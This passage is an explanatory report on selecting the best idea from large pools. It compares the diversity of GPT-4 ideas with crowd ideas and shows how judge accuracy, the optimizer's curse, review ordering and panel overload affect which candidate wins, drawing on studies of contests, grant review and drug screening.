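In Boussioux and colleagues' contest for sustainable business ideas, the crowd supplied 54 of the solutions and the researchers produced the other 180 with GPT-4 in 2023. They generated half of the AI solutions in separate sessions and the other half within one session, asking each time for something different. Evaluators rated the crowd's solutions as more novel, and the most novel solutions were more likely to come from the crowd. They rated the AI solutions higher for financial and environmental value.

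Asking the AI for something different closed most of the gap in average novelty between its solutions and the crowd's. Business Data Solutions (2026), summarising *The Crowdless Future?*, reports mean novelty ratings of 3.51 for the crowd, 3.47 for AI solutions produced after such a request, and 3.23 for AI solutions from separate sessions. But solutions can each seem novel and still resemble one another. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed the data and found an average similarity of 0.38 among the crowd's solutions, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 among GPT-4's, depending on the prompt.

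### Ways to get more variety

Terwiesch and colleagues also tested several ways to increase diversity on the college-products brief. The table gives the diversity score (one minus the average similarity between ideas) for pools of 100 ideas. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is more informative than the exact scores.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
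| Four models from different companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, drafting short ideas and then revising them to differ | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt for 100 ideas | 0.679 |
| Existing ideas that a model made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, a separate session for each idea | 0.452 |

The usual way to run best-of-N, with each candidate generated in a fresh session, is the worst method in the table. When a model can see its earlier ideas, it can avoid them, and the score rises from 0.452 to 0.679. Boussioux and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The wording of the request also matters. Asking for bolder ideas backfired, and many of the revised products converged on the same features, particularly scents.

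The best recent evidence is for personas, which tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person. When Deng and colleagues gave each session a random persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, coverage rose from 89 combinations to 208, the same as for people. With famous fitness entrepreneurs as personas, it reached only 164. When the model was given random personas and also drafted short ideas and revised them to differ, coverage reached 264. Newer models did about as well with this combination, with 263 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 274 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A similar draft-and-revise procedure did not make people's ideas more varied.

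Personas don't always increase variety, however. In the data from Boussioux and colleagues, random personas raised the similarity of GPT-4's solutions from 0.56 to 0.62 in one type of search and from 0.60 to 0.68 in the other. Those pools held only about 30 solutions each and came from a much older model, but a seeker should still measure the effect of personas on its own task before relying on them.

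The draft-and-revise method seemed more effective in 2024 than it probably was. Meincke and colleagues compared 35 prompts, and this one reduced the average similarity between ideas from 0.377 to 0.255, almost as low as for the students' ideas. But it ran on a newer version of GPT-4 than most of the others. Terwiesch and colleagues later got 0.244 from a similar version with an ordinary prompt, so much of the improvement may have come from the model. When Meincke and colleagues used the same version for both prompts in longer sessions, the share of repeated ideas fell only from 13.8% to 11.7%, and the advantage disappeared after about 750 ideas.

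Rewording a request seems to make a model repeat its most common ideas less often, without clearly adding new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that asked the model to avoid the answers most models would give. The strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

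Pooling several models did almost as well as the students in the table, but it added little beyond the most varied model in the pool, GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.756 by itself. Pooling is more useful for avoiding the risk of picking a bad model. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not in the pool, scored only 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers.

Generating many more ideas helps only modestly. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased a GPT-4o pool from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell by about an eighth. Making a model's word choices more random also helped little in Deng and colleagues' tests. A moderate increase in randomness raised coverage from 89 combinations to 97, and a larger increase produced gibberish.

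These tests of remedies measured variety, but none established whether the more varied pool contained a better best idea. GPT-4's ideas did well with customers, so a remedy that lowers their average quality could hurt a seeker more than the extra variety helps.

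## How much of a large pool's value is lost when judges make mistakes?

The earlier table of expected maxima shows the value a seeker can expect if the judge always picks the best candidate. With a less accurate judge, the seeker loses some of that value, and the size of the loss depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

### Accuracy multiplies the value of the pool

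Measure quality and scores in standard deviations above their averages, and assume that the two are jointly normal. This means that each follows a bell curve and that quality rises with score along a straight line, with some scatter around it. Any candidate's quality is then the sum of two parts:

quality = ρ × score + remainder

The remainder is the part of quality that the score does not capture. It averages zero and is unrelated to the score. The seeker picks the highest of N scores, and the expected value of that score is M(N), the figure in the normal column of the earlier table. Because the remainder is unrelated to the score, it still averages zero for the winner. So:

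expected quality of the chosen candidate = ρ × M(N)

| Pool size (N) | ρ = 1 (perfect judge) | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 1.93 | 1.16 |

With a judge at 0.8, 10 candidates give the seeker 1.23, almost the same as the 1.25 from 100 candidates and a judge at 0.5. With a judge at 0.3, even 10,000 candidates give the seeker less than either.

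The seeker loses a share 1 − ρ of the pool's value, whatever the pool's size. When ρ is 0.5, the seeker loses half. Larger pools have more value to lose, so the loss grows from 0.77 standard deviations with ten candidates to 1.62 with 1,000. The widening gap in Samadi and colleagues' olympiad pipeline fits this pattern.

As the pool grows, a smaller drop in the judge's accuracy is also enough to cancel the gain from adding more candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 gains nothing if ρ falls by 23%, from 0.5 to about 0.39, because 0.39 × 3.24 is about 1.25, the same as with 100 candidates. Going from 10 to 100, it would take a 39% drop to cancel the gain, but going from 1,000 to 10,000, it would take only 16%. Such a drop is a real risk if the same people have to read ten times as many entries.

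A judge's accuracy depends partly on how much the candidates in a pool vary in quality. If a score is the true quality plus an error, then ρ = 1/√(1 + e²), where e is the typical size of the errors divided by the spread of quality in the pool. Errors as large as the spread give a ρ of 0.71, and errors 1.7 times as large give 0.5. If the candidates are more alike and the spread halves while the errors stay the same, ρ drops from 0.5 to 0.28. A judge will therefore be less accurate on a pool of similar samples from one AI model, or on the candidates left after a screen has removed the obvious failures.

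### Why the winner disappoints

Even a seeker who has chosen sensibly should expect the winner to be worse than its score suggests. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. A high score usually reflects both real quality and errors in the candidate's favour, so picking the highest score favours candidates with such errors.

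Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, according to the passage quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in value, because the best option then needs less luck to get the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for such cases, but that conclusion stood.

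In a large pool, the winning idea's estimated value can far exceed its true worth. Suppose a company collects product ideas whose true worth averages $2 million, with a standard deviation of $1 million, and its judge makes unbiased estimates that have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 with true worth. Among 100 ideas, the one with the highest estimate will, on average, be estimated at about $7.0 million and truly be worth about $3.3 million. With 1,000 ideas, the winner's estimate rises to about $8.5 million, but its true worth rises to only about $3.6 million.

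The seeker can correct the winner's estimate by shrinking it towards the average. When the estimates are in the same units as quality, the seeker multiplies the winner's lead over the average by ρ². In the example, a lead of $5.0 million becomes $1.25 million. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a general method that uses all the estimates to calculate how far to shrink each one towards the average.

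To shrink correctly, the seeker needs an estimate of ρ, ideally from past candidates with known results. Without them, the seeker can have two equally good judges score the same candidates separately. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores equals ρ², so a correlation of 0.25 implies a ρ of 0.5. If the judges share some errors, this method overestimates ρ.

Measuring the winner again on new data also gives a fair estimate of its quality, because the errors in the new measurement didn't affect which candidate was chosen. Netflix used a holdout set for this in its contest. The winning team did almost as well on the holdout set as on the quiz set, because a score averaged over a huge number of ratings contains very little error.

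### When a larger pool makes the choice worse

The company with 1,000 ideas fell further short of its expectations than it would have with 100, but it still ended up with a better idea. As long as ρ stays the same and is above zero, the formula always gives a better result for the larger pool.

The formula can fail badly when a judge makes rare but gross mistakes. For example, a judge's scores might usually have a 0.8 correlation with quality, but the judge might misread one candidate in 100 so completely that it gets the top score regardless of its quality. With ten candidates, the judge has a 90% chance of misreading none, and the chosen candidate is on average 1.11 standard deviations better than the typical one. With 100 candidates, a misread one wins 63% of the time, and the expected advantage falls to 0.73 standard deviations. With 1,000, a misread candidate wins almost every time,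 so the choice is little better than a random pick. The best pool size for this judge is between 20 and 25. Automatic checks that pass some wrong answers can cause the same problem.

Adding candidates that are harder to judge can also lower the expected quality of the winner. If a judge scores 100 familiar proposals with errors half as large as the real differences in quality, the top-scored proposal should be 2.24 standard deviations above average. Suppose 100 unfamiliar proposals are then added that are just as good on average and just as varied, but the judge's errors on them are three times as large as the real differences. Large errors produce extreme scores, so an unfamiliar proposal now wins nearly every time, and the winner's expected quality falls to about 0.79 standard deviations above average.

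Here, shrinking each score toward the average according to its reliability changes which proposal the seeker chooses. A familiar proposal keeps 80% of its lead over the average and an unfamiliar one keeps 10%, and the larger pool is no longer harmful. When every score is equally reliable, shrinking lowers the seeker's expectations but doesn't change the ranking of the candidates.

### Bigger screens and better screens in drug discovery

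The pharmaceutical industry has spent decades enlarging its pools of candidate drugs. In the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold, and automated screening has cut the cost of testing compounds tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that a decline in the accuracy of judging candidates could explain why the cost per drug rose despite these gains.

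Scannell and Bosley's model is close to the one above. Each candidate drug has a result on a test, such as an experiment on cells or mice, and a true usefulness in patients. The two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The company takes forward only the candidates that score above a threshold on the test, and a larger library of compounds allows a higher threshold. Scannell and Bosley calculate what share of the selected candidates are good enough to succeed.

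Suppose one compound in 100 is good, the company keeps the top one in 10,000, and ρ is 0.4. By their formula, about 21% of the selected compounds are good. If the company tests ten times as many compounds and keeps only the top one in 100,000, the share rises to 28%. If it instead improves the test so that ρ is 0.5, the share rises to 35%, about the same as if it had tested a hundred times as many compounds with the original test.

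Scannell and Bosley find that over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in ρ, which measures how well a test predicts results in patients, matters more than a tenfold change in the number of compounds. When ρ is very low, even a vastly larger library hardly helps. They note that many people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 small or undetectable, while nobody would overlook a tenfold gain in throughput. Managers can easily count the compounds tested, but they can only guess at ρ.

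The model also suggests that several weak tests may not replace a strong one. In one comparison, a tenth of all candidates are good, and each test on its own would pass a tenth of all candidates. When tests are used in sequence, they are as closely correlated with one another as with the truth. A single test with a ρ of 0.9 has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Two tests in a row at 0.7 need 33, and three at 0.6 need 70. In both sequences, a smaller share of the selected candidates are good than with the single test. An extra test can even make the selection worse if it largely repeats the previous test and has little relation to success in patients.

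This shows that falling accuracy could have cancelled the industry's gains, but not that it did. Scannell and Bosley suggest that accuracy fell because accurate disease models lead to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases for which only poor models exist. This hypothesis is difficult to test because companies rarely measure these correlations. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says that training AI on data from poor biological models just produces more wrong answers per second.

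### How accurate are expert judges?

Measuring ρ directly requires a record of how the candidates turned out. *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2014) compares ratings of raw ideas for household products with the products' eventual sales. The products came from Quirky, a company that developed ideas submitted by its online community. Ideas rated one standard deviation higher tended to have sales rates about 50% higher. Panels of ordinary consumers predicted success better than experts did, and as few as 20 consumers gave a reliable rating. But sales figures exist only for ideas that a company has developed, so a study like this cannot measure how many good ideas the company turned down.

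Research grants seldom have a clear outcome to check reviewers' scores against, so most studies of grant reviewers measure whether they agree with each other. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an unusually large test at an American medical school. The school invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease, offered $2,500 for each of the top 12, and received 150 proposals. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school's faculty and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities, and each proposal received about 14 scores.

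Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in the evaluators' scores. With so many proposals, chance alone would explain about 7%, so the true figure is roughly 20%. By the reasoning about pairs of judges, a single evaluator's score then has a correlation of about 0.45 with the verdict of a very large panel of similar evaluators, and an average of 14 scores has a correlation of about 0.88. These figures probably overestimate ρ, because a large panel can also be wrong.

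Evaluators systematically gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more flaws. When the researchers ranked the proposals using only the evaluators closest to each one, proposals moved an average of 31.8 places from their positions in the full panel's ranking. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by an average of about 50 places, so the choice of judges greatly affected the ranking.

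Evaluators also gave lower scores to very novel proposals. The researchers measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's standard medical keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. Other things being equal, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, which is about one standard deviation of all the scores. Most of the drop occurred in the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty raised the score.

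The evidence for this novelty penalty is weaker than the evidence on specialists. Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random but could not assign novelty at random, so they adjusted for differences in topic, presentation and the applicants' records, which they could do only for the 72 proposals from within the university. They also cannot rule out that very novel research is less likely to succeed. If the penalty is a mistake, however, it is a serious one for a seeker who hopes to find something exceptional, and averaging more scores will not remove it, because most evaluators make the same mistake.

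### Judges who see each other's scores

Review panels usually discuss their opinions, in the hope that each judge will catch what another has missed. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when judges learn one another's scores. Across two competitions for medical research proposals, 369 evaluators completed 761 reviews of 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw a range of scores that the researchers had made up and attributed to other reviewers, and could then revise their own.

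Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. The scales ran to eight points in one competition and nine in the other. The study's design may explain some of the difference between the cut and the rise, because evaluators whose first scores were very high could only see lower ones, and vice versa. Among evaluators whose first scores were in the middle, the difference was smaller, with a cut of 0.66 points and a rise of 0.50.

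In the second competition, evaluators also explained their decisions. Those who saw lower scores mostly wrote about the proposal itself, often pointing out weaknesses. Those who saw higher or similar scores more often wrote that they trusted their own judgement or agreed with the others. Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses.

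To estimate the effect on real decisions, the researchers looked at 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' actual scores. Evaluators lowered their scores in 40 of these reviews and raised them in 14. The revisions would have replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other. Lane and colleagues did not track how the proposals turned out, so nobody knows whether the new winners were better. Scores for the same proposal did become more alike, but judges who have seen each other's scores will agree more even if they have learned nothing about the proposal, so the seeker can no longer use their agreement to estimate ρ.

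Independence may also help earlier, when people are generating ideas. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) compared groups that worked together throughout with groups whose members first worked alone. The groups whose members started alone had more and better ideas, and were better at telling which of their ideas were good.

### Averaging, voting, ranking or delegating

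Adding judges can improve the choice more than adding candidates. If one judge has a ρ of 0.5, the average score from three such judges with unrelated errors has a ρ of 0.71. With 100 candidates, that raises the expected quality of the choice from 1.25 to 1.77. Keeping one judge and adding 900 candidates would raise it only to 1.62. Ten judges would reach a ρ of 0.88. The benefit is much smaller if the judges make similar mistakes. When half of the variation in their errors is common to all judges, three judges reach a ρ of only 0.58, and no number of judges can get above 0.63.

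Averaging is only one way to combine opinions. Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024), in *Organizational Selection of Innovation*, simulated a company with 100 projects, three judges and enough money for ten projects. Each project belongs somewhere on a ten-point range of subject matter, and so does each judge's expertise. The further apart the two are, the larger the judge's errors. The simulation compares these rules:

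- Averaging takes the mean of the judges' scores.
- Voting counts how many judges think a project is worth doing at all.
- Ranking has each judge put the projects in order, then adds up their positions.
- Delegation gives each project to the judge who knows most about it.

Voting did badly. When the judges had the same expertise, an average of 31 of the 100 projects received all three votes, so the company had to choose its ten largely by lot. Csaszar and Eggers (2013), in *Organizational Decision Making*, studied companies that approve or reject each project separately. Böttcher and Klingebiel report that majority voting usually does better than averaging for that task. Yes-or-no votes are enough to decide whether a project is worthwhile, but they provide too little information to pick the best few of 100.

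Ranking did better than averaging when there were few judges. With three equally expert judges, the ten chosen projects included the best of the 100 in about 63% of simulations under ranking and 58% under averaging. The paper illustrates why with three projects whose true values are 3, 2 and 1. Two judges put the best project first, with scores of 7.1 and 4.4, but the third gives it −11.7. That one mistake puts its average below that of the second-best project. Under ranking, the same mistake can only move the best project from first place to last on one judge's list, and it still wins.

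Ranking protects the seeker against the large errors that make large pools dangerous. It is less useful with more judges, because large errors then tend to cancel out and ranking discards information about how much better one project is than another. In the simulations, averaging began to outperform ranking at roughly ten judges. Averaging also improved relative to ranking when each judge saw only ten of the 100 projects, because ranking treats first place in a weak batch the same as first place in a strong one.

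Delegation beat every other rule when the judges' specialisms differed enough and the company knew whom to ask. About 13 judges using ranking, or 15 using averaging, could match three well-chosen specialists. But most of delegation's advantage over ranking disappeared once the company sent about 13% of projects to the wrong specialist. It may be hard to tell who the right specialist is for a really new idea.

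All these results come from simulated judges who have no biases, do not influence one another and do not try to help their favourites. None of the rules would correct a dislike of novelty that all the judges shared. Adding judges who are likely to have different biases might help. Wimbauer, Figge and Haeussler (2019), in *Distant Search, but Local Implementation?*, studied 869 ideas from contests that a German carmaker held in 2010. The company's experts evaluated the ideas, and the crowd voted on them. The crowd's favourites were more novel than the experts'.

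Wimbauer and colleagues then checked which ideas the company had put into practice eight years later. A considerable proportion had been among the crowd's favourites but not the experts'. This suggests that the experts had overlooked ideas the company later found useful, although implementing an idea doesn't prove it was good. We also learn little about the crowd's mistakes, because a crowd that liked many novel ideas would catch some that the experts had missed even if most of its favourites were poor. Wimbauer and colleagues note earlier research in which crowds were swayed by pictures and simple writing. A seeker could use the crowd's votes to choose some rejected ideas for a second look, without letting the crowd pick the winner.

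## What happens to human judges when entries pile up?

A human judge's accuracy, ρ, may fall as the pool grows.

Judges can face four different problems when entries pile up, though people tend to call them all fatigue. Judges have less time for each entry. They may get tired during a long session. Their standards may drift as they work through a sequence, so that an entry judged tenth gets a different mark than it would have if judged first. And their attention may narrow to what they already know. The evidence is much better for some of these problems than for others, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

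### The size of the job

Google received about 150,000 ideas for its Project 10^100, an open call to the public. According to netidee's *Crowd Evaluations* (2022), which cites Google's announcement, 3,000 employees helped evaluate them and the work took "much longer than expected". IBM had 50 senior executives spend several weeks on more than 50,000 ideas from its "Innovation Jams". BP received over 120,000 suggestions for dealing with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

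By one widely repeated estimate, a Fortune 100 company spends $500 and four hours of staff and management time on each idea. *Comparing Pineapples with Lilikois* (Banken, Seeber and Maier, 2019) traces the estimate to a 2004 book by Robinson and Schroeder. At that rate, Google's evaluation would have cost $75 million and taken 200 hours of each employee's time.

At four hours per idea, IBM's executives would each have needed 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to review their share of about 1,000 ideas. They finished in weeks. Even if they did nothing else for four weeks, they had less than ten minutes per idea. The $500 estimate is probably for taking an idea through a company's whole process, and a first reading costs far less.

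Evaluation can also fall to a few people. Schnier, Raasch and Schweisfurth, in *Crowding-Out or Crowding-In?*, studied a manufacturer with more than 90,000 employees, where staff submitted and evaluated 185,681 ideas between 2004 and 2018. Half of the evaluators assessed only one idea a year, while 10% of all evaluators were responsible for more than 70% of the ideas. A decision took 127 days on average.

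### Crowded organisations choose the familiar

In *Distant search, narrow attention*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) studied which suggestions organisations respond to when they receive many. Their data covered 105,127 suggestions from outsiders to 922 organisations. Piezunka writes in an article for INSEAD, a business school, that the data came from a leading provider of crowdsourcing software and that the organisations ranged from city governments to companies in 14 industries.

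The researchers used text and network analysis to measure how far each suggestion was from what the organisation already knew. They distinguished between content, structural and personal distance. Each kind independently made an organisation less likely to pay attention to a suggestion, and crowding made all three effects stronger.

Crowding strengthened the effect of distance, and an example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a company receives 100 suggestions, 10 of them unfamiliar, and has time to consider 20 properly. If an unfamiliar suggestion is half as likely as a familiar one to be considered, the company considers about one unfamiliar suggestion on average. If it receives 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them unfamiliar, and its preferences stay the same, it still considers about one. But if crowding makes an unfamiliar suggestion only a fifth as likely as a familiar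 one to be considered, the average falls to about 0.4, even though the company has received ten times as many unfamiliar suggestions.

Judging by the students' ratings of each other's product ideas, unfamiliar ideas aren't better on average. But an organisation that wanted only familiar ideas would have little reason to ask outsiders. Greve (2015) concludes in *Online Suggestion Boxes* that an organisation receiving many suggestions will use an unfamiliar idea only if it is exceptional.

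Piezunka compares evaluators facing many suggestions to people who return from holiday to a full inbox and deal with the easiest messages first. He adds that many organisations feel pressure to act on a fixed percentage of the suggestions they receive. The target then rises with the number of suggestions, and the quickest way to meet it is to pick ones that are easy to carry out. If he is right, the target causes part of the problem, and that part would persist even if evaluators were well rested.

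The organisations in the study were not randomly assigned large or small pools of suggestions, so those that attract many may differ in other ways. Attention is also a poor guide to quality. An organisation may ignore a distant suggestion because it would never work there.

An organisation's choices also affect what people submit later. *Coevolutionary Lock-in in External Search* argues that contributors infer what an organisation wants from the ideas it has chosen. People whose ideas don't fit tend to stop submitting or to change what they submit. The analysis covered 1.44 million ideas, according to ESMT Berlin's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* (2024). An organisation that picks familiar ideas one year may therefore have fewer unfamiliar ones to choose from the next.

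### Busy panels at an engineering firm

Inside a company, researchers can see the rejected proposals as well as the chosen ones. *Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) covers all 556 research proposals that employees of a multinational engineering consultancy submitted between 2006 and 2008. Panels of senior staff fully funded 244 proposals, partly funded 186 and gave the other 126 nothing.

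As in the medical-school study, the researchers measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that were new, but they compared the pairs with employees' descriptions of their own skills instead of published research. Panels gave the most to proposals in which about a quarter of the pairs were new. Around 39% of proposals were more novel than that, and among these, the more novel ones tended to get less.

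A typical proposal was in a batch of about 44 that a panel considered together, and the largest batch had 118. Criscuolo and colleagues found that the decline in funding for very novel projects was steeper when the other proposals in the batch had a greater combined length. They conclude that overloaded panels fall back on incremental projects.

The published coefficients suggest that busy panels concentrated their money on moderately novel projects, at the expense of both the most familiar and the most novel ones. When workload rose by one standard deviation, a project at the 90th percentile of novelty lost about 6 percentage points of its requested funding compared with a moderately novel one, and a project at the 25th percentile lost about 7. Both figures are rough because the statistical model allows funding shares below zero and above one.

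Reading time was probably not the main constraint, since 44 proposals averaging a little over 200 words come to about 10,000 words, which takes less than an hour to read. Discussion takes longer, especially when nobody on the panel knows the subject. One person involved in the decisions complained of having "a whole mass of applications" and no chance to talk to the applicants.

Criscuolo and colleagues studied one firm and could not observe how the projects turned out. The panels may have been right to turn down some of the novel projects.

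### The penalty for being judged first

*Good to Go First?* (Bian, Greenberg and colleagues, 2021) studied an innovation fund in Beijing that awards young technology companies between 200,000 and 1 million yuan. Software assigned each written proposal to five experts, who marked it out of 100. The experts worked at an off-site hotel and could not talk to one another. HKU Business School's *After you. No, really* reports that the data covered 400 experts and 2,938 proposals from 2016 and 2017, with just over 30 proposals per expert.

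The proposal one expert read first was usually read later by the other four, so Bian and colleagues could compare marks for the same proposal in different positions. Experts gave the first proposal they read a mark more than 8% lower than they would have given it later. The researchers calculate that a company whose proposal was read first needed total assets in the top tenth to do as well as a company with assets in the bottom tenth whose proposal was read later.

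That comparison makes the penalty sound larger than it is. Total assets measure a company's size, and if experts gave little credit for size, even a small penalty would outweigh a large difference in assets. The penalty also usually affects only one of a proposal's five marks. If only one expert marks a proposal 8% lower, its total falls by about 1.6%. With 30 proposals per expert, about 15% of proposals would be evaluated first by at least one of their five experts. For those near the funding cutoff, a 1.6% drop could decide the result.

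The researchers' explanation is that experts calibrate their marks as they read. Experts avoid high marks at first, before they have seen the range of proposals, especially in a selective competition, and settle on a standard as they go. Those with a venture capital background gave lower marks throughout, particularly to the first proposal they read.

### Marks that rise with practice

Standards can also drift over much longer periods. O'Connor and Cheema (2018), in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, found that marks rose in three different settings. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* gives the details. In one setting, the three main judges on the television show *Dancing With the Stars* gave 5,511 scores over 20 seasons, and their averages rose from season to season. In another, which covered 991 course sections at an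 American university, instructors gave higher grades the more often they had taught a course, and the average grade rose from a B+ to an A− over about 20 repetitions.

The dancers and students might really have improved, although the researchers found no sign that this explained the rise. O'Connor and Cheema avoided this problem with an experiment in which 168 people rated ten short stories in random order, one a day over two weeks. Ratings still rose along the sequence. The raters found the task quicker and more enjoyable as they went on, but did not think they had become more generous. O'Connor and Cheema suggest that raters mistake the growing ease of the task for a quality of the story.

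The effect is small, according to the Association for Psychological Science. It still works against whoever comes early, as the Beijing penalty does.

### Does tiredness make judges worse?

Neither study shows that judges get tired. The Beijing experts were harshest on their first proposal, when they were freshest. The story raters read only one story a day, so tiredness had no chance to build up, and they said the work was getting easier. Both studies also measured average marks, which might stay the same even if tired judges were worse at telling good entries from bad.

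Research on *decision fatigue* addresses tiredness more directly. *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* defines it as a gradual tendency towards mentally easier choices the longer someone works without a break. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes some of the best-known evidence. Israeli parole boards made more favourable decisions early in the day and again after lunch. Doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day.

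These patterns may have other causes. Patients who come in late may differ from those who come in the morning, and a board may not hear its cases in random order. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) object in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* that most of the evidence comes from patterns researchers found in existing records without committing to an analysis in advance. They ran their own test at a national telephone service where health professionals judge callers' medical needs, and found no evidence of decision fatigue. *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue* cites the opposite result for similar work, with nurses making more cautious decisions about callers.

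The closest evidence about innovation comes from the engineering firm. Criscuolo and colleagues knew the order in which one of its panels had discussed 267 of the proposals. They found that novelty counted against a project more towards the end of a meeting. By their coefficients, a fairly familiar project received about 0.8 percentage points more of its requested funding for each place later it was discussed, while a very novel one received no more.

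Tiredness could produce that result, but so could a meeting running late, even if the judges were alert. Judges may also give higher marks as they gain practice, which could explain why familiar projects gained. To isolate tiredness, researchers would have to give judges entries of known quality, randomise the order and the breaks, and hold the time per entry constant. They would then check whether accuracy fell, regardless of any change in the average mark. Without such a test, tiredness among contest judges remains plausible but unproven.

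### Batches of similar ideas

Another way to help judges is to make each comparison easier. Banken and colleagues tested this with 66 online workers and 100 ideas from a contest for virtual-reality apps. Two of the researchers had already sorted the ideas into good and bad. Each worker saw 30 ideas, in six sets of five, and deleted the ones they thought were bad. For 25 of the workers, all the ideas were for entertainment apps, while the other 41 saw a random mixture.

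| | Random sets | Similar sets |
|---|---|---|
| Bad ideas deleted | 36% | 43% |
| Good ideas deleted | 28% | 30% |
| Correct decisions overall | 44% | 51% |

Workers with similar sets rated the effort of the task at 1.8 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.9 for the others. But they felt just as overloaded with information.

About 2 of the 6.5 percentage points in the accuracy gain arose because the entertainment ideas included a somewhat higher share of good ones and workers kept most of what they saw. Entertainment apps may also be easier to judge than apps for healthcare or education. Accuracy was low in both groups. About three quarters of the ideas were bad, so a worker who deleted everything would have been right more often than the average worker in either group.

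The workers spent about 15 seconds on each idea, and the exercise cost $237.60, or $2.38 per idea, a tiny fraction of $500. But a seeker who wants one excellent idea can't easily accept a check that removes nearly a third of the good ones. Similar sets, if they help at all, seem to help people reject more bad ideas but not keep more good ones.

### Reviewing gives judges ideas of their own

At the manufacturer with 185,681 ideas, reviewing led evaluators to submit more ideas of their own, a benefit that a seeker could easily overlook. Schnier and colleagues found that evaluators were 205% more likely to submit an idea on a day when they reviewed someone else's than on the day before. Some of that jump could come from people doing both jobs while logged in. But the likelihood was still about 30% higher two and three days later, and the effect lasted roughly two weeks. The increases start from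 a low base, since only about one evaluator in 200 submitted anything on an average day.

The ideas evaluators had after a review were 19% more valuable than their other ideas, though no more novel. Evaluators seemed to take a problem from the idea they had reviewed and propose a different solution to it. Reviews of unfamiliar topics were almost three times as effective at prompting new ideas as reviews of familiar ones.

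Heavy workloads weakened the effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in days with one or two reviews raised the likelihood of a new idea by 75%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in days with three or more raised it by 39%. Even the heavier load was better than no reviewing, but three ideas a day is light compared with the workload in a large contest. An evaluator with hundreds of entries to read may have no time to think of anything new. Crowding may also reduce the number of these extra ideas by drawing evaluators away from unfamiliar topics.

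### Random order, breaks, smaller batches and more judges

Random order stops the same entrants, such as those who submit early, from always being at a disadvantage, but it doesn't make anyone a better judge. The Association for Psychological Science points out that it also doesn't stop ratings from rising along a sequence, and recommends telling judges about the pattern and giving them an explicit standard. If several judges read the entries in the same random order, they all penalise the same entry. Random order works better when each judge gets a different one, because an entry that comes first for one judge may come thirtieth for another, and much of the drift averages out.

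Breaks can help if tiredness is the problem, but they don't give judges more time per entry unless the deadline also moves. It is unclear whether judges have to recalibrate after a break.

Smaller batches give each judge less to read, but they also make more of the readings a judge's first. If a contest has 1,000 entries and each is read five times, judges do 5,000 readings. With batches of 50, 100 of those readings (2%) are a judge's first, compared with 500 (10%) with batches of ten. HKU Business School describes several remedies, including starting each judge on proposals from an earlier year, letting judges look at several entries before they begin marking, and having software correct the first mark afterwards. One practice entry per judge adds 2% to the reading with batches of 50 and 10% with batches of ten.

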